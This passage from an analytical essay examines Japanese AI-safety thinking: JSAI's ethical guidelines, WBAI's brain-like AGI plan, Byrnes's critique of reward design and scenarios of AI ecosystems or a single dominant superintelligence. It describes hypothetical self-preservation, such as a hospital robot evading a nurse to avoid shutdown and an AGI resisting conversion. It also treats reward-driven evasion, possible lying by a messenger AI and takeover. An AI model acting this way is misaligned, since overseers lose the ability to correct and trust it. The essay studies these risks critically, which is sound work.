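JSAI, the society for AI researchers, instead wrote rules for its own members. In June 2016 Matsuo, who led its ethics committee, explained that AI was booming and he feared someone outside the field would publish something like "three laws of AI" without careful thought. He also didn't want the rules to become a tool for politics or marketing. The committee included a science fiction writer and a science journalist as well as academics. According to JSAI, the committee put a draft up for discussion at the society's annual meeting, took comments online and from ethics specialists, and finished a revised version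 in December 2016. The board approved it in 2017 as the society's ethical guidelines.

The revision changed how the document describes the danger. In the preamble to the June draft, JSAI's committee warned that AI's generality and potential autonomy might affect humanity in areas its developers could not foresee, and that their work might do harm whether or not they intended it. The preamble to JSAI's *Ethical Guidelines* (2017) mentions only "abuse or misuse" as a danger, and the Japanese text describes autonomy as something AI researchers are trying to achieve. This was a step away from the AGI safety debate, where accidents matter at least as much as misuse. Some of the concern remains in Article 1, which tells members to try to eliminate threats to human safety when they design, develop or operate AI.

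The ninth and last article is unusual because it applies to AI itself. An AI must be able to follow the guidelines as JSAI's members do if it is to become a member of society, or something close to one. JSAI did not predict that AI would join society, nor did it give duties to the software of 2017. Yamakawa left out the condition when he told the Future of Life Institute that future AI should abide by the same principles as researchers.

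Even with the condition, the article goes beyond treating AI as a tool. Article 2 does treat it as one, because it forbids members from using AI with the intention of harming others and so holds the user responsible. Suppose a manager orders an AI to copy a rival's confidential designs, and it does. If the AI is only a tool, only the manager has done wrong. Under Article 9, the AI has also failed, because the guidelines require respect for other people's information and property. To be fit to join society, it would have had to refuse the order.

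This makes the article hard to reconcile with the ministry's principle of controllability. A machine that can refuse bad orders can also misunderstand a good order and refuse it. One of Yamakawa's slides on this side of autonomy showed a robot disobeying an order so that it would not break. He noted that such a decision might be right in some sense but one nobody had expected. JSAI did not explain how to tell a principled refusal from a malfunction, or specify who would decide whether an AI had qualified. The article is best read as a statement that membership of society would come with obligations, and as a reason to start discussing what they are.

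### What WBAI took from Asilomar

In January 2017 Matsuo attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. The conference led to the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements on research, ethics and longer-term issues. One is that development teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. The last is that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

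WBAI and Ayako Fukui of Araya, Ryota Kanai's company, helped the institute translate the principles into Japanese. When the translation appeared, WBAI announced that the principles had greatly influenced its philosophy.

The dates suggest that the foreign contacts influenced WBAI's main aims less than this implies. Yamakawa described AIs as common property in July 2015, a year and a half before the Asilomar conference and five months before the founding of OpenAI, which also began with a promise to develop AI openly for everyone's benefit. The July date comes from Yamakawa himself, but the interview with Ono confirms that he held the two top-level goals at about that time. He also told Ono that WBAI would consider safety and develop its technology in the public interest.

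His slides from January 2017, presented after the conference but before the institute published the principles, already contained his main aims. One diagram connected WBAI's vision of harmony between AI and humanity to six of the ministry's eight numbered principles, leaving out security and privacy. He ended the lecture by hoping that the first AGI would be a global public good that is kind to everyone, which is very close to the mission he gave the institute in April. Later in 2017 he added numbers from the better-known Asilomar principles to the same diagram.

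Matsuo could have brought ideas back from California in time for the January lecture, so the slides alone are weak evidence. The 2015 texts are better evidence, and they show that WBAI's leader already wanted shared ownership, harmony with people and methods of control. WBAI may still have meant what it wrote about influence, since an organisation can become more confident in a view it has held for years, or give it more prominence, after hundreds of well-known researchers endorse something similar. WBAI also had an obvious reason to be generous to the principles on the day it was promoting them.

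WBAI's ideas about risk drew on foreign work. Yamakawa says that his interest in controlling AI before it surpasses people drew on Bostrom, and that his worry about machines that protect themselves drew on Omohundro. He had taken up both ideas before Asilomar. There is a stronger case that EcSIA, with its trade-off between happiness and survival, and Article 9 were developed independently. JSAI's committee had finished its revised text by December 2016, and the Asilomar principles have no equivalent of Article 9 because they give duties to the people who build and use AI, not to AI itself.

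### Three meetings in Tokyo

In October 2017, a two-day symposium in Tokyo called AI and Society drew 560 people. A smaller meeting, Beneficial AI Tokyo, followed on 12 October. According to the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, the organisers of the smaller meeting were the university's AI centre, Araya and two British research centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

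The organisers openly wanted to connect Japan to an existing network. In *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*, Kanai told the ministry that groups abroad were settling AI guidelines through gatherings like Asilomar, and that Japanese activity needed to link up with them. CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* places the Tokyo meeting in a series with Asilomar and a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. WBAI was not an organiser, although Matsuo sat on the advisory council and spoke on a panel. Araya had become a second link between Japan and the English-speaking groups, and it hosted another such conference in 2023.

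About 90 people spent the day discussing subjects from privacy to technical AI safety and arms races. They could not attribute remarks to one another afterwards, so that everyone could speak freely. The meeting produced a statement, *Cooperation for Beneficial AI*, which called for AI to be safe, reliable and "in alignment with the values of the communities in which it will be deployed". This standard is more local than the values of humanity as a whole, and it could permit an AI to behave quite differently from one community to another. The statement did not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

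That omission probably reflects what most participants cared about. In *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, Krakovna (2017), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported that most people she met at the symposium were more interested in near-term ethics, though also curious about long-term problems. Her impression, based on a week in the country, was that Japanese researchers were more willing than Western ones to discuss human-level AI and consciousness.

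The next day, 14 people met at Araya's office to discuss how to avoid a dangerous race to build AGI. GoodAI, a Czech company trying to build AGI, organised the workshop with the AI Roadmap Institute. Yamakawa took part for Dwango's laboratory, which had already helped GoodAI with a public competition on general AI. The workshop continued work, already described in *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), on the concern that developers in a winner-takes-all race would skimp on safety and break agreements.

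Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership reported that the participants disagreed about whether a race was bad. Some thought competition useful and wanted to manage the race rather than prevent it. They also considered different forms that AGI might take. A single self-improving system would probably let one winner take everything. A "Swiss Army knife" of separate expert components might spread power more widely, because different groups could control different components.

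WBAI's plan also involved many components, but it took the opposite approach to control and would make all of them available to everybody. This would remove one motive for racing, because nobody needs to hurry to own something that will be free. It could also help a less careful competitor catch up by downloading everyone else's progress and skipping the safety tests. The workshop's participants did not settle how much developers should publish or how to stop the first AGI's creators from becoming a target. WBAI was already sharing its code publicly on GitHub.

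## Brain-like design as a safety argument

WBAI's members wanted to copy the brain because they thought it was the quickest route to AGI and hoped it would make AGI safer. They focused far more on speed. *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) describes the method in detail and promises in its subtitle to accelerate AGI development, but has no section on safety. The safety arguments are scattered across interviews, slides and a few sentences of that paper.

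### Why copy the brain?

Yamakawa observed that no single theory covers the whole of intelligence, so an AGI will probably combine many mechanisms. The number of ways to combine them is enormous. For example, a system with 20 modules has 380 possible connections if any module can send signals to any other. An engineer can include or leave out each connection, which gives 2<sup>380</sup> wiring diagrams, or about 10<sup>114</sup>, and must still decide what each module does. Computers could search for a good design automatically, but Yamakawa did not expect anyone to have enough computing power for this soon.

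The brain is a working example of general intelligence, so following its wiring rules out nearly all of these options. Yamakawa accepted that an AGI need not resemble a brain, but he thought researchers with different theories could agree on a brain-like architecture as a milestone. The plan depends on the hypothesis that engineers can reproduce what the brain does by combining machine learning modules that each have a well-defined job.

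Brain-like design needs people who understand both neuroscience and programming, who are rare. WBAI therefore split the work between neuroscientists, who write a standard description called the brain reference architecture, and programmers, who build software from it. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021), which adapted the method for robots that learn as they develop, presented this split as a way for many brain scientists and developers to work on one large system.

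### From brain circuits to software

Yamakawa chose to describe the brain at an intermediate level of detail, which neuroscientists call mesoscopic. A map of only the large structures, such as the hippocampus and the cerebellum, would not give a programmer enough detail, and a model of the chemistry inside every neuron would be very hard to design and slow to run.

The smallest unit at this level is the uniform circuit, a group of neurons in one region that are nearly all of the same type. A neuron can detect chemically which type of neuron is sending it a signal, but it treats all senders of that type alike. A programmer can therefore represent the group's output as one named input to the next piece of software.

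The brain reference architecture has two parts. One is the brain information flow, a graph of the brain's anatomy. Its nodes are circuits, and its arrows are bundles of axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. The entries record details such as the number of cells, the chemical messenger they use and the species the data came from. Yamakawa called the result "chimeric" because he relied mainly on human data for the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, but often had to use data from monkeys and rodents for the rest.

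The other part is the hypothetical component diagram, which Yamakawa took from software engineering. Each box has a function, and each line between boxes is labeled with the information that passes along it. The boxes and lines have to match circuits and connections in the graph. The diagram is hypothetical because nobody can guarantee that the real circuit performs the function given in the box. WBAI was willing to register diagrams that contradicted one another if each passed an inspection.

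It is hard to get from the graph to the diagram. Neuroscientists usually learn what a circuit does by finding activity that matches something they can observe, such as neurons that fire when a rat reaches a particular place. This rarely works for circuits far from the senses and muscles, where signals mix many kinds of information. Yamakawa's alternative, the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method, starts from anatomy, which is known for almost the whole brain, at least in rodents. It has three steps:

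1. Map the connections in and around a region, decide what overall job the region does, and check that at least one software design could do that job.
2. Break the job into smaller functions in as many ways as possible, and assign the functions to circuits that have suitable connections.
3. Reject every candidate that conflicts with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

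Ayako Fukawa and colleagues first used the method to find circuits near the hippocampus that could track an animal's position from its own movements. Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) then applied it to the hippocampus and its surroundings in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*. They compared this area to the software that lets a robot map a building while working out where it is on the map. Their type of model can't contain loops, but the brain has many, so they assigned each connection either to predicting the next moment or to inferring the current situation from the senses. They ran no new simulations, but argued that the design should work because it extends robot software that already works.

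The last step of SCID can only eliminate candidate diagrams. If three diagrams fit everything neuroscientists know, the method can't identify the right one, which may be a fourth that nobody thought of. This is a minor problem for an engineer who only wants working software, but a bigger one for anyone arguing that the software is safe because it works like a person.

### Dopamine as an error signal

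Yamakawa illustrated the method with the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Many neuroscientists think they work like an actor-critic learner, a type of program that learns from reward. The actor chooses what to do. The critic estimates how much reward each situation will lead to. After each step, the program calculates how wrong the estimate was:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

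Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) is the critic's estimate for the old situation and *V*(*s*′) is its estimate for the new one. The discount γ is slightly below one, which makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a rat at a junction expects 4 units of reward. It turns left and finds no food, but smells cheese ahead and now expects 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5. This is better than expected, so the critic raises its estimate for the junction and the actor becomes more likely to turn left next time. If the rat had found a dead end worth nothing, the error would have been −4, so the critic would have lowered its estimate and the actor would have become less likely to turn left.

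In Yamakawa's diagram, a uniform circuit in the striatum corresponds to the component that calculates the value of actions. A cluster of neurons called the substantia nigra pars compacta corresponds to the component that calculates the error, and the dopamine signal from these neurons corresponds to δ. Two other circuits correspond to the remaining components. A programmer who has never heard of the substantia nigra could write the software from this diagram. However, Yamakawa adapted the example from existing neuroscience, so it shows how the notation works but does not test whether SCID can discover anything.

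Programmers would begin with simple hand-written rules in each component and gradually replace them with parts that learn. They would later merge components that different teams had built for the same circuit, so that knowledge from one task could help with another. To check that the software was still brain-like, they would compare its wiring, its components' behaviour and timing, and its overall performance with the reference architecture. Yamakawa also suggested disabling part of the software to see whether it failed as a patient with a brain injury does, but none of these checks is designed to reveal the system's goals.

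The project was still far from complete in 2023. A University of Tokyo publication list shows that Yamakawa and his colleagues were working that year on a database of connections taken from neuroscience papers and on a new version of SCID. Ichisugi's team was designing its own brain-like AGI. In 2025, Ichisugi and colleagues reported that the individual parts worked and that they expected to be able to combine them.

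### How this differs from copying a person

Whole brain emulation would mean copying one person's brain in enough detail for the copy to behave like that person. It would require a scan of that person's synapses, the connections that store what the person has learned. WBAI's map contains nobody's memories, so a system based on it would start out ignorant and have to learn.

Yamakawa also distinguished his approach from simulating the physics of the brain. He thought a simulation could probably produce human-like intelligence if neuroscientists knew the right equations, but they couldn't yet observe the whole brain in enough detail to find them. He hoped his own approach would one day be useful for mind uploading.

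A supporter of whole brain emulation can argue that an accurate copy of a kind and sensible person will also be kind and sensible. WBAI can't argue this, because it isn't copying anyone. It would have to choose its AGI's innate drives and then shape the AGI's character through training.

### Does thinking like a human mean wanting what humans want?

The main safety argument goes roughly like this:

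1. An AI with the architecture of a human brain will think much as people do.
2. If an AI thinks much as people do, it will more easily come to share their values, and they will more easily predict what it does.
3. So a brain-like AGI will be safer than one with an alien design.

Yamakawa made the claim about values in his 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute. In the 2021 paper he claimed less, saying that such an AI would be most useful for its "familiarity with humans" in conversation. Arakawa (2019), in *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, told a conference that a similar "constitution" would give people and machines a common background. He hoped this would make it easier for them to understand each other and communicate, but he put a question mark after both benefits.

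A brain-like architecture would probably have some of the effects its proponents hoped for. Ichisugi expected an artificial brain to be able to use tools designed for people and learn from ordinary teaching materials. This is plausible, but these are abilities, and a machine doesn't come to care about people by learning arithmetic from a school textbook.

The same applies to understanding feelings. Yamakawa's childcare machine would have to work out why a child is upset, and a brain-like design might help with that. But a bully can use the same understanding to hurt a child. The machine would also need the goal of making the child feel better, and the argument includes no reason to expect a brain-like design to provide it.

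Similarly, a brain-like design could make a machine's mistakes easier to predict, but its behavior would be much harder to predict if people misjudged its motives. A teacher can often guess where a pupil will go wrong in long division because she once made the same mistakes, and she could do this with a machine that learned the way she did. But people fall for con artists because they misjudge their motives, even though con artists have ordinary human brains.

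Arakawa saw that the human model was imperfect. One of his slides reads "(Some) humans are bad, really bad", and the next point is that people can become mentally ill. He suggested that researchers could simulate people, learn where badness comes from and then control it in AI. They might also learn how to treat mental disorders. In 2021, Yamakawa similarly suggested that knowledge of human cognitive impairments might help with problem behaviour in brain-like AI.

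This answer has some merit, because researchers could stop a simulation, switch off one circuit and replay the same situation many times, which they can't do to a person. But they would first have to build something capable of behaving badly. That is fairly safe if the simulation is small and isolated, but much less safe if the bad behavior appears only in systems clever enough to hide it. Understanding a problem also doesn't always lead to a cure. Doctors know a great deal about dopamine's role in addiction, but addiction is still very hard to treat.

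Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) made much the same concession in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which surveys eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. They acknowledged that the human brain is an odd model for safety, since people wage war and favour their own group, and that even copying an exemplary mind such as Gandhi's would raise hard questions. They therefore proposed copying some traits, such as the robustness of human perception and the ability to cooperate and to work out what others are thinking, while leaving out known flaws.

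WBAI can't be so selective without changing its plan, because it wants to cover the whole brain. Ichisugi's plan to leave out animal emotions and desires was more selective, and came ten years before Mineault and colleagues' work. But his plan undermines the idea that a brain-like machine will have human values, because it relies on engineers being able to change the motives while keeping the rest.

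### Can anatomy determine motives?

In the actor-critic equation, the reward *r* is a number supplied from outside. The same circuits, with the same dopamine signal, could therefore teach a rat to look for cheese, a child to seek praise or a trading program to make money. A programmer who matched the anatomy of the basal ganglia perfectly would still have to decide what counts as a reward.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has developed this point furthest. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026) divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia. Its output is useless at first, and it learns from experience. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and sends the rewards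 that train the Learning Subsystem. On this account, people and squirrels want different things largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things, such as social status in people and burying nuts in squirrels.

Byrnes then asked which drives an AGI would need in order to be intelligent. He thought it would probably need curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human activity. He didn't think it would need sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness. He cited high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, do science and answer questions about ethics correctly without wanting to act ethically. He concluded that a brain-like AGI will have "radically nonhuman" motives by default, because developers will copy the part of the brain that learns and write their own reward function.

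The division is a simplification, and neuroscientists may dispute where Byrnes drew the line. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that motives depend heavily on signals the learning circuits do not produce themselves. Others have reached similar views. The neuroscientist who wrote Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specific training goals into the brain, which might teach different parts of the cortex different things.

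Byrnes used his division to criticise Jeff Hawkins, an American entrepreneur and brain theorist who also wants to build intelligent machines by copying the brain. Hawkins argued that copying the cortex is safe because it has no goals of its own. Byrnes replied that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself, and the danger depends on the steering part people attach to it.

WBAI has a better answer than Hawkins, because a whole brain includes a hypothalamus and a brainstem. If engineers copied these accurately, the machine might get some version of human social instincts. But WBAI is least equipped to copy these parts. In his overview of the approach, Yamakawa highlighted the neocortex, basal ganglia, hippocampus and amygdala, all of which Byrnes assigns wholly or mostly to learning. Outside the neocortex, Yamakawa often had to use animal data. His colleagues did apply SCID to the brainstem, but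 to study eye movements, not social instincts.

The level of detail is another obstacle. The graph can show that the hypothalamus sends signals to a group of dopamine neurons, but a loving parent and a sociopath presumably both have that connection. They may differ in how strong it is or what triggers it. A map of uniform circuits may capture some of this difference because it includes cell counts and rough connection sizes, but it was designed to show which circuits communicate, not what makes a person feel guilty.

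So anatomy constrains motivation only weakly at this level of detail. It shows where rewards enter and how they change behaviour. Researchers who wanted the machine to care about people would also have to work out how human social instincts produce those rewards, or invent a substitute.

Ichisugi and Byrnes agree that engineers will choose the rewards but draw opposite conclusions. Ichisugi saw an opportunity to make machines that enjoy being useful. Byrnes thinks engineers will probably get the rewards wrong, because nobody knows how to write one that reliably makes an AGI do what its supervisor wants. The hospital robot that dodges a nurse to keep earning points is a small example of what worries him. The two probably arrived at their shared premise separately, since Byrnes credits Hawkins's writing with pushing him toward the two-part picture and Ichisugi published his version in Japanese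 in 2014.

### Are brain-like modules easier to inspect?

Arakawa also hoped that simulated humans would help people understand machine learning systems, which are usually black boxes. The argument seems to be that each module has the same known job as the corresponding brain region, and that an inspector who knows every module's job can work out what the whole system is doing. If so, a brain-like AGI would be easier to inspect than one enormous network.

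Neuroscientists don't know what most brain regions do, which weakens this argument because a module's label is often a guess about the brain. Yamakawa wrote that they had described the operating principles of only a few regions, which is why he needed SCID.

A wrong guess about what a brain circuit does may not make the software much harder to inspect. A module built to calculate prediction errors may well do so even if the corresponding brain circuit does something else. But in that case, the software is easy to inspect because engineers built it from labelled parts, which they could do without copying a brain. Ichisugi's 2008 argument that people could control a machine made of parts they understood applies equally well to designs that aren't based on the brain.

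Labels also become less reliable once the modules start to learn. Yamakawa acknowledged that machine learning components often behave somewhat differently than their designers intended, and that this is much harder to manage when a system has several of them. His solution of replacing hand-written parts one at a time would help programmers notice which replacement caused a change, but not understand what was happening inside the new part.

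Bad behaviour might not be located in any one module either. Suppose the hospital robot has a brain-like design. Its memory module retrieves the fact that the nurse comes at noon, its critic predicts that being switched off will end all reward, and its actor selects the back corridor. Each module has performed its labelled function, so an inspector would have to follow all three steps to see that the robot was avoiding the nurse.

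The design does give the inspector a place to start. If one signal carries the prediction error, engineers can record it and look for situations that turn out much better or worse than the robot predicted. A sharp drop whenever the nurse approached would be a useful warning. This is an advantage over a network in which nobody knows where such a signal is, or whether there is one. But researchers can also use methods from neuroscience to study AI that doesn't resemble a brain, as Mineault and colleagues recommend, so the advantage may shrink as those methods improve.

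### Does publishing the design make AGI safer?

Open development is meant to prevent a monopoly on AGI and remove the reason to race through a shared design. But even if WBAI could keep its own system in common ownership, the reason to race would disappear only if other developers joined in. In 2021 Yamakawa cited a survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, that found at least 72 AGI projects at the end of 2020. The total had barely changed since 2017, but 15 of the projects were new, and most of those came from the private sector. The survey was about ethics, risk and policy, but Yamakawa used it only to describe the competition.

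WBAI tried to attract outsiders. In 2019 it supported the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which software agents took tests inspired by animal cognition. People at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ran the contest, and WBAI's $4,000 prize, out of $32,000 in total, was for the most biologically plausible entry. The prize was a sensible way to interest students in the brain, but it would not persuade a large company to give up its own plans.

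Open publication could also make AGI more dangerous. In the conclusion to his series, Byrnes rated several research programmes. He gave "negative 5 stars" to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms, because he wants people to learn how to use a brain-like AGI safely long before anyone can build one. He gave the full five stars to reverse-engineering human social instincts.

By this standard, WBAI has mostly studied the wrong brain functions, focusing on abilities rather than motivation. By 2021 its researchers had applied SCID, or begun applying it, to navigation, signals between areas of the neocortex, eye movements, the claustrum (a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex) and imagination. The method might suit motivation too, since it is meant for regions where neuroscientists know the connections better than the functions. A public map of the circuits behind compassion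 would also be much less useful than a map of those behind abilities to someone who only wanted a more capable machine.

A commenter, apparently Byrnes, estimated in a discussion of the 2026 LessWrong essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that the steering part of the brain contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. Describing them all at that rate would take centuries, though researchers might not need all of them to understand compassion. The commenter wants a large project to map the brain's connections, partly to find out which groups to study first.

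The essay argues that any project that gets close to emulating a human brain will make dangerous discoveries along the way, because researchers will learn enough to improve other AI systems before they learn enough to copy a person, and other developers will use whatever helps them. The commenter agreed with this criticism as it applies to projects that aim at full emulation.

This criticism applies to WBAI at least as strongly. An emulation project could in principle copy circuits without understanding them, whereas WBAI aims to explain what each circuit does in a form that any programmer can use. Partial success is also more likely to be useful in WBAI's case, since working models of the cortex, hippocampus and basal ganglia might together make a very capable machine before anyone has finished modelling the hypothalamus. WBAI also publishes as it goes, so it would have no chance to hold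 back a dangerous result.

Some other criticisms of emulation don't apply to WBAI. Scanning a human brain and running an accurate copy would be extremely expensive, and a small error might change the copy's personality. WBAI doesn't need to scan a brain or preserve anyone's personality.

On LessWrong, the commenter and the essayist disagreed about whether researchers can separate safe neuroscience from dangerous neuroscience. The commenter thought they could, because developers don't need to understand compassion to build AGI. The essayist agreed that studying reward functions was probably safe but doubted that it would be enough, because a mind that can rewrite itself may not keep its original motives.

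WBAI's openness has probably done little harm so far, since the most capable AI systems weren't built from brain maps.

### What language models did to the argument

WBAI's safety arguments depend on brain-like AGI arriving first, or at least being able to compete with whatever does. A safe design that arrives years late can't stop an unsafe one from doing damage in the meantime. In 2015, Yamakawa had good reasons to think the brain would be the quickest guide to AGI. By 2021 he was describing OpenAI's results with language models as "remarkable", but still listed the company as one project among many.

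Language models then reached general ability in a different way. Their developers trained very large networks to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. They did not have to choose among 10<sup>114</sup> wiring diagrams because they used a fairly uniform design and let training organise it. Yamakawa was right that there are far too many designs to search one by one, but using brain anatomy was not the only way to avoid that search.

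Language models also weaken the claim that a machine needs a human "constitution" to communicate well with people, because they learned to do so from human writing. But the distinction between understanding and wanting applies to them too, so a model that describes kindness well doesn't necessarily share human values.

Brain-like AGI could still matter if it comes second, but WBAI can no longer argue that its design will make the first AGI safe. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he adds that he doesn't really know. If he is right, people will still have to decide what to put in its reward function.

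### Brain-like AGI as an interpreter

Yamakawa responded by giving brain-like AGI a different purpose. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-type AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"; Yamakawa, 2024), a one-page piece for a university symposium in Niigata, he no longer assumed that brain-like AGI would come first. He expected a superintelligence to be hard to control, which is also the starting point of Post-Singularity Symbiosis. He thought someone else would probably build it and people would need a way to get along with it.

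He argued that alignment research is limited because it treats a superintelligence as a tool to control. A superintelligence might try to preserve itself and react to its circumstances with something like pain. If so, he thought consistency required people to recognise it as a new kind of being with sovereignty and dignity. He proposed "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligences would respect each other's sovereignty and dignity and both would adjust, whereas ordinary alignment requires only the machine to adjust.

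Human-brain-type AGI would help the two sides to trust each other. It would think like a person but at close to the speed of a superintelligence. People could also match its computations to activity in the nervous system, and so recognise states such as pain and empathy. Yamakawa called this "brain-based interpretability" and noted that it would be useful for ordinary alignment too. He suggested five roles:

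| Role | What the brain-like AGI would do |
|---|---|
| Explainer | Serve as a simulator that helps a superintelligence to understand how people think and act |
| Messenger | Explain a superintelligence's reasoning, and the debates among superintelligences, to people |
| Preserver | Carry on human culture, with values and a virtual body similar to a person's |
| Successor | Survive and develop as humanity's descendant, with people's support |
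| Advocate | Argue among superintelligences for the survival and welfare of living people |

The explainer is the most convincing of these. A superintelligence that wanted to treat people well might learn something from a working model of a human mind. But it would have to want that already, since a superintelligence that wanted to manipulate people would find the same model just as useful.

The messenger has a harder job, because thinking quickly doesn't guarantee that it will understand a superintelligence's plans. A keen amateur could spend a year studying one move by a shogi program and still know only that the move wins. The brain-like AGI might be in the same position, and the people relying on it couldn't easily tell whether it had understood the plans, simplified them too much or lied. They could examine its brain-like activity for signs of deception, but they would be relying on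 the same uncertain labels that make its modules hard to inspect.

Mutual alignment also requires the superintelligence to have a reason to take part. Two countries respect each other's sovereignty partly because each can hurt the other or offer it something. People may have little to offer a superintelligence and no way to threaten it. Yamakawa's moral argument gives people a reason to respect the superintelligence, but the reverse holds only if the superintelligence already cares about consistency or fairness. An advocate might try to persuade it to care, but it is hard to see why it would listen.

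Two of the roles also conflict with the others. Only the advocate's role is specifically to keep living people alive. A successor that flourishes and a preserver that keeps human culture alive would both fulfil their roles even if every human had died. This standard of success is close to Yamakawa's "very personal view" from 2017 that what deserves to last is intelligence of some kind.

He planned to prepare design information for a human-brain-type AGI and publish it as early as possible, so that people could convert the first AGIs to this type, whoever built them. He did not explain how to convert a language model, which has no hippocampus to rearrange. Perhaps the first AGI could instead help engineers build a new brain-like system from the published design.

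The timing would be difficult in either case, because people can only convert an AGI, or order it to build its replacement, while they still control it. By Omohundro's argument, an AGI would probably resist conversion to protect its goals. So the bridge would have to be ready before people needed it, but in 2025 Ichisugi's team was still designing its architecture.

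## Scenarios for living among many AIs, 2017 to 2022

In 2015 Yamakawa described an ecosystem in which many AIs and people would live together, but he did not show that it was likely or would be peaceful. In 2018 Takahashi examined what would lead to such an ecosystem rather than to a single dominant machine. In 2019 Yamakawa examined how the ecosystem's members could avoid fighting one another.

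### Four outcomes

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sorted the long-term future of AI into four outcomes. He presented the paper in Japanese in June 2018, at a JSAI session where Yamakawa (2018) also spoke. The English translation came out five years later.

| Outcome | Could one AI come to dominate? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | No, because AI never reaches human level | AI can't act without human instructions |
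| Ecosystem | No, because AI stops improving before it gets that far | Many autonomous AIs depend on one another and on people |
| Multipolar | Yes, but treaties or other outside factors prevent it | Several powerful AIs exist, and one might still take over |
| Singleton | Yes, and one does | A single superintelligence is in control |

Takahashi thought nobody would be able to shut down the AI ecosystem, because too much would depend on it, as too much now depends on the internet and the power grid. If the AIs or the connections between them were complex enough, nobody would be able to predict what the whole system would do either.

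He assumed that people will eventually build any technology that is physically possible and pays for itself. He also assumed that inventions spread to everyone after a while and that temporary imbalances of power even out, apart from the occasional accident. These assumptions favour outcomes with many AIs, because a singleton can arise only if it gets far enough ahead before its rivals catch up. Someone who expects the leading company to keep its best methods secret for years would reject these assumptions.

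### Limits on a machine's design

Takahashi listed six constraints that could decide between the outcomes. One, the constraint on autonomy, was that engineers might be unable to build a machine that handles exceptions and changes as well as a person does. He did not think physics ruled out such a machine. If a machine performed the same computations as the connections in a human brain, a materialist should expect it to have the same abilities. But nobody knew how much it would cost to design one.

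A machine may also be unable to design a better version of itself. Takahashi thought this depended on whether intelligence is "nearly decomposable", the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's term for systems made of fairly separate modules. Suppose a machine has ten modules, with 100 possible designs for each. It would have to search 10<sup>20</sup> combinations if it could only test all the modules together, but only 1,000 designs if it could test each module alone. Takahashi pointed out that nobody had shown that the brain, or any machine with human-level abilities, could be divided into such modules. WBAI's whole plan depended on a similar hypothesis.

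### Energy and experiments

Physics sets a minimum price for most computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. This is called the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it comes to

1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit.

Takahashi estimated that one arithmetic operation on *N*-bit numbers erases between *N* and *N* log *N* bits. For *N* = 10, he put the minimum energy at roughly 10<sup>−18</sup> joules. This seems about ten times too high. Erasing 10 bits takes at least 2.9 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules, and erasing 10 × log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 33 bits, takes at least 9.5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules.

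On his figures, the human brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second on 10 watts, or 10<sup>−15</sup> joules per operation. This is 10,000 to 35,000 times the minimum, rather than the 1,000 times his estimate implies.

Takahashi concluded that physics allows an ordinary device to compute as much as a brain, and the correction leaves even more room for this. He also concluded that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. The Landauer limit is a poor reason to believe this, though it may be true of real hardware. A 10-megawatt data centre working at the higher of the corrected figures could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second, equivalent to ten billion brains. At Takahashi's original figure, it could match a billion. He also noted that the limit doesn't apply to computations that erase nothing, as in some quantum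 computers.

His constraint on physical experiments is more convincing. A machine that wants better hardware has to test new materials and devices, and if a test takes a month, thinking faster won't shorten it. Simulations can help when the new behaviour follows from known physics. But to discover the basic properties of matter, a computer has to simulate it in such fine detail that the simulation usually takes longer than the real process. An AI could run many experiments in parallel, but it would still have to wait whenever one depended on the result of another.

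### Why a small lead may not be enough

Takahashi also considered competition between AIs that have similar resources and incomplete information about one another. The winner would be the one that could predict what its rivals would do before they could react, but the computation this requires grows quickly with each step ahead. If every AI has ten options at each step, looking one step further means considering ten times as many possibilities. An AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power could therefore look only three steps further. Takahashi argued that the benefits of computing power generally grow only logarithmically, so a slightly cleverer AI couldn't be sure of fending off the others.

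The argument is weaker than it looks because it is based on an AI that searches by brute force. Shogi programs learn which sequences of moves are worth examining instead of examining them all, and a program that does this better can beat one running on a much faster computer. Seeing three steps further ahead could also be decisive if the trap closes within those steps.

Takahashi also defined dominance very strictly. He took the term "decisive strategic advantage" from Bostrom, who meant a lead big enough to allow complete world domination, and redefined it as having an effective answer to every possible move by an opponent. Few conquerors have met that standard, since an army can lose several battles and still win the war. An AI might therefore control the world long before it met his definition.

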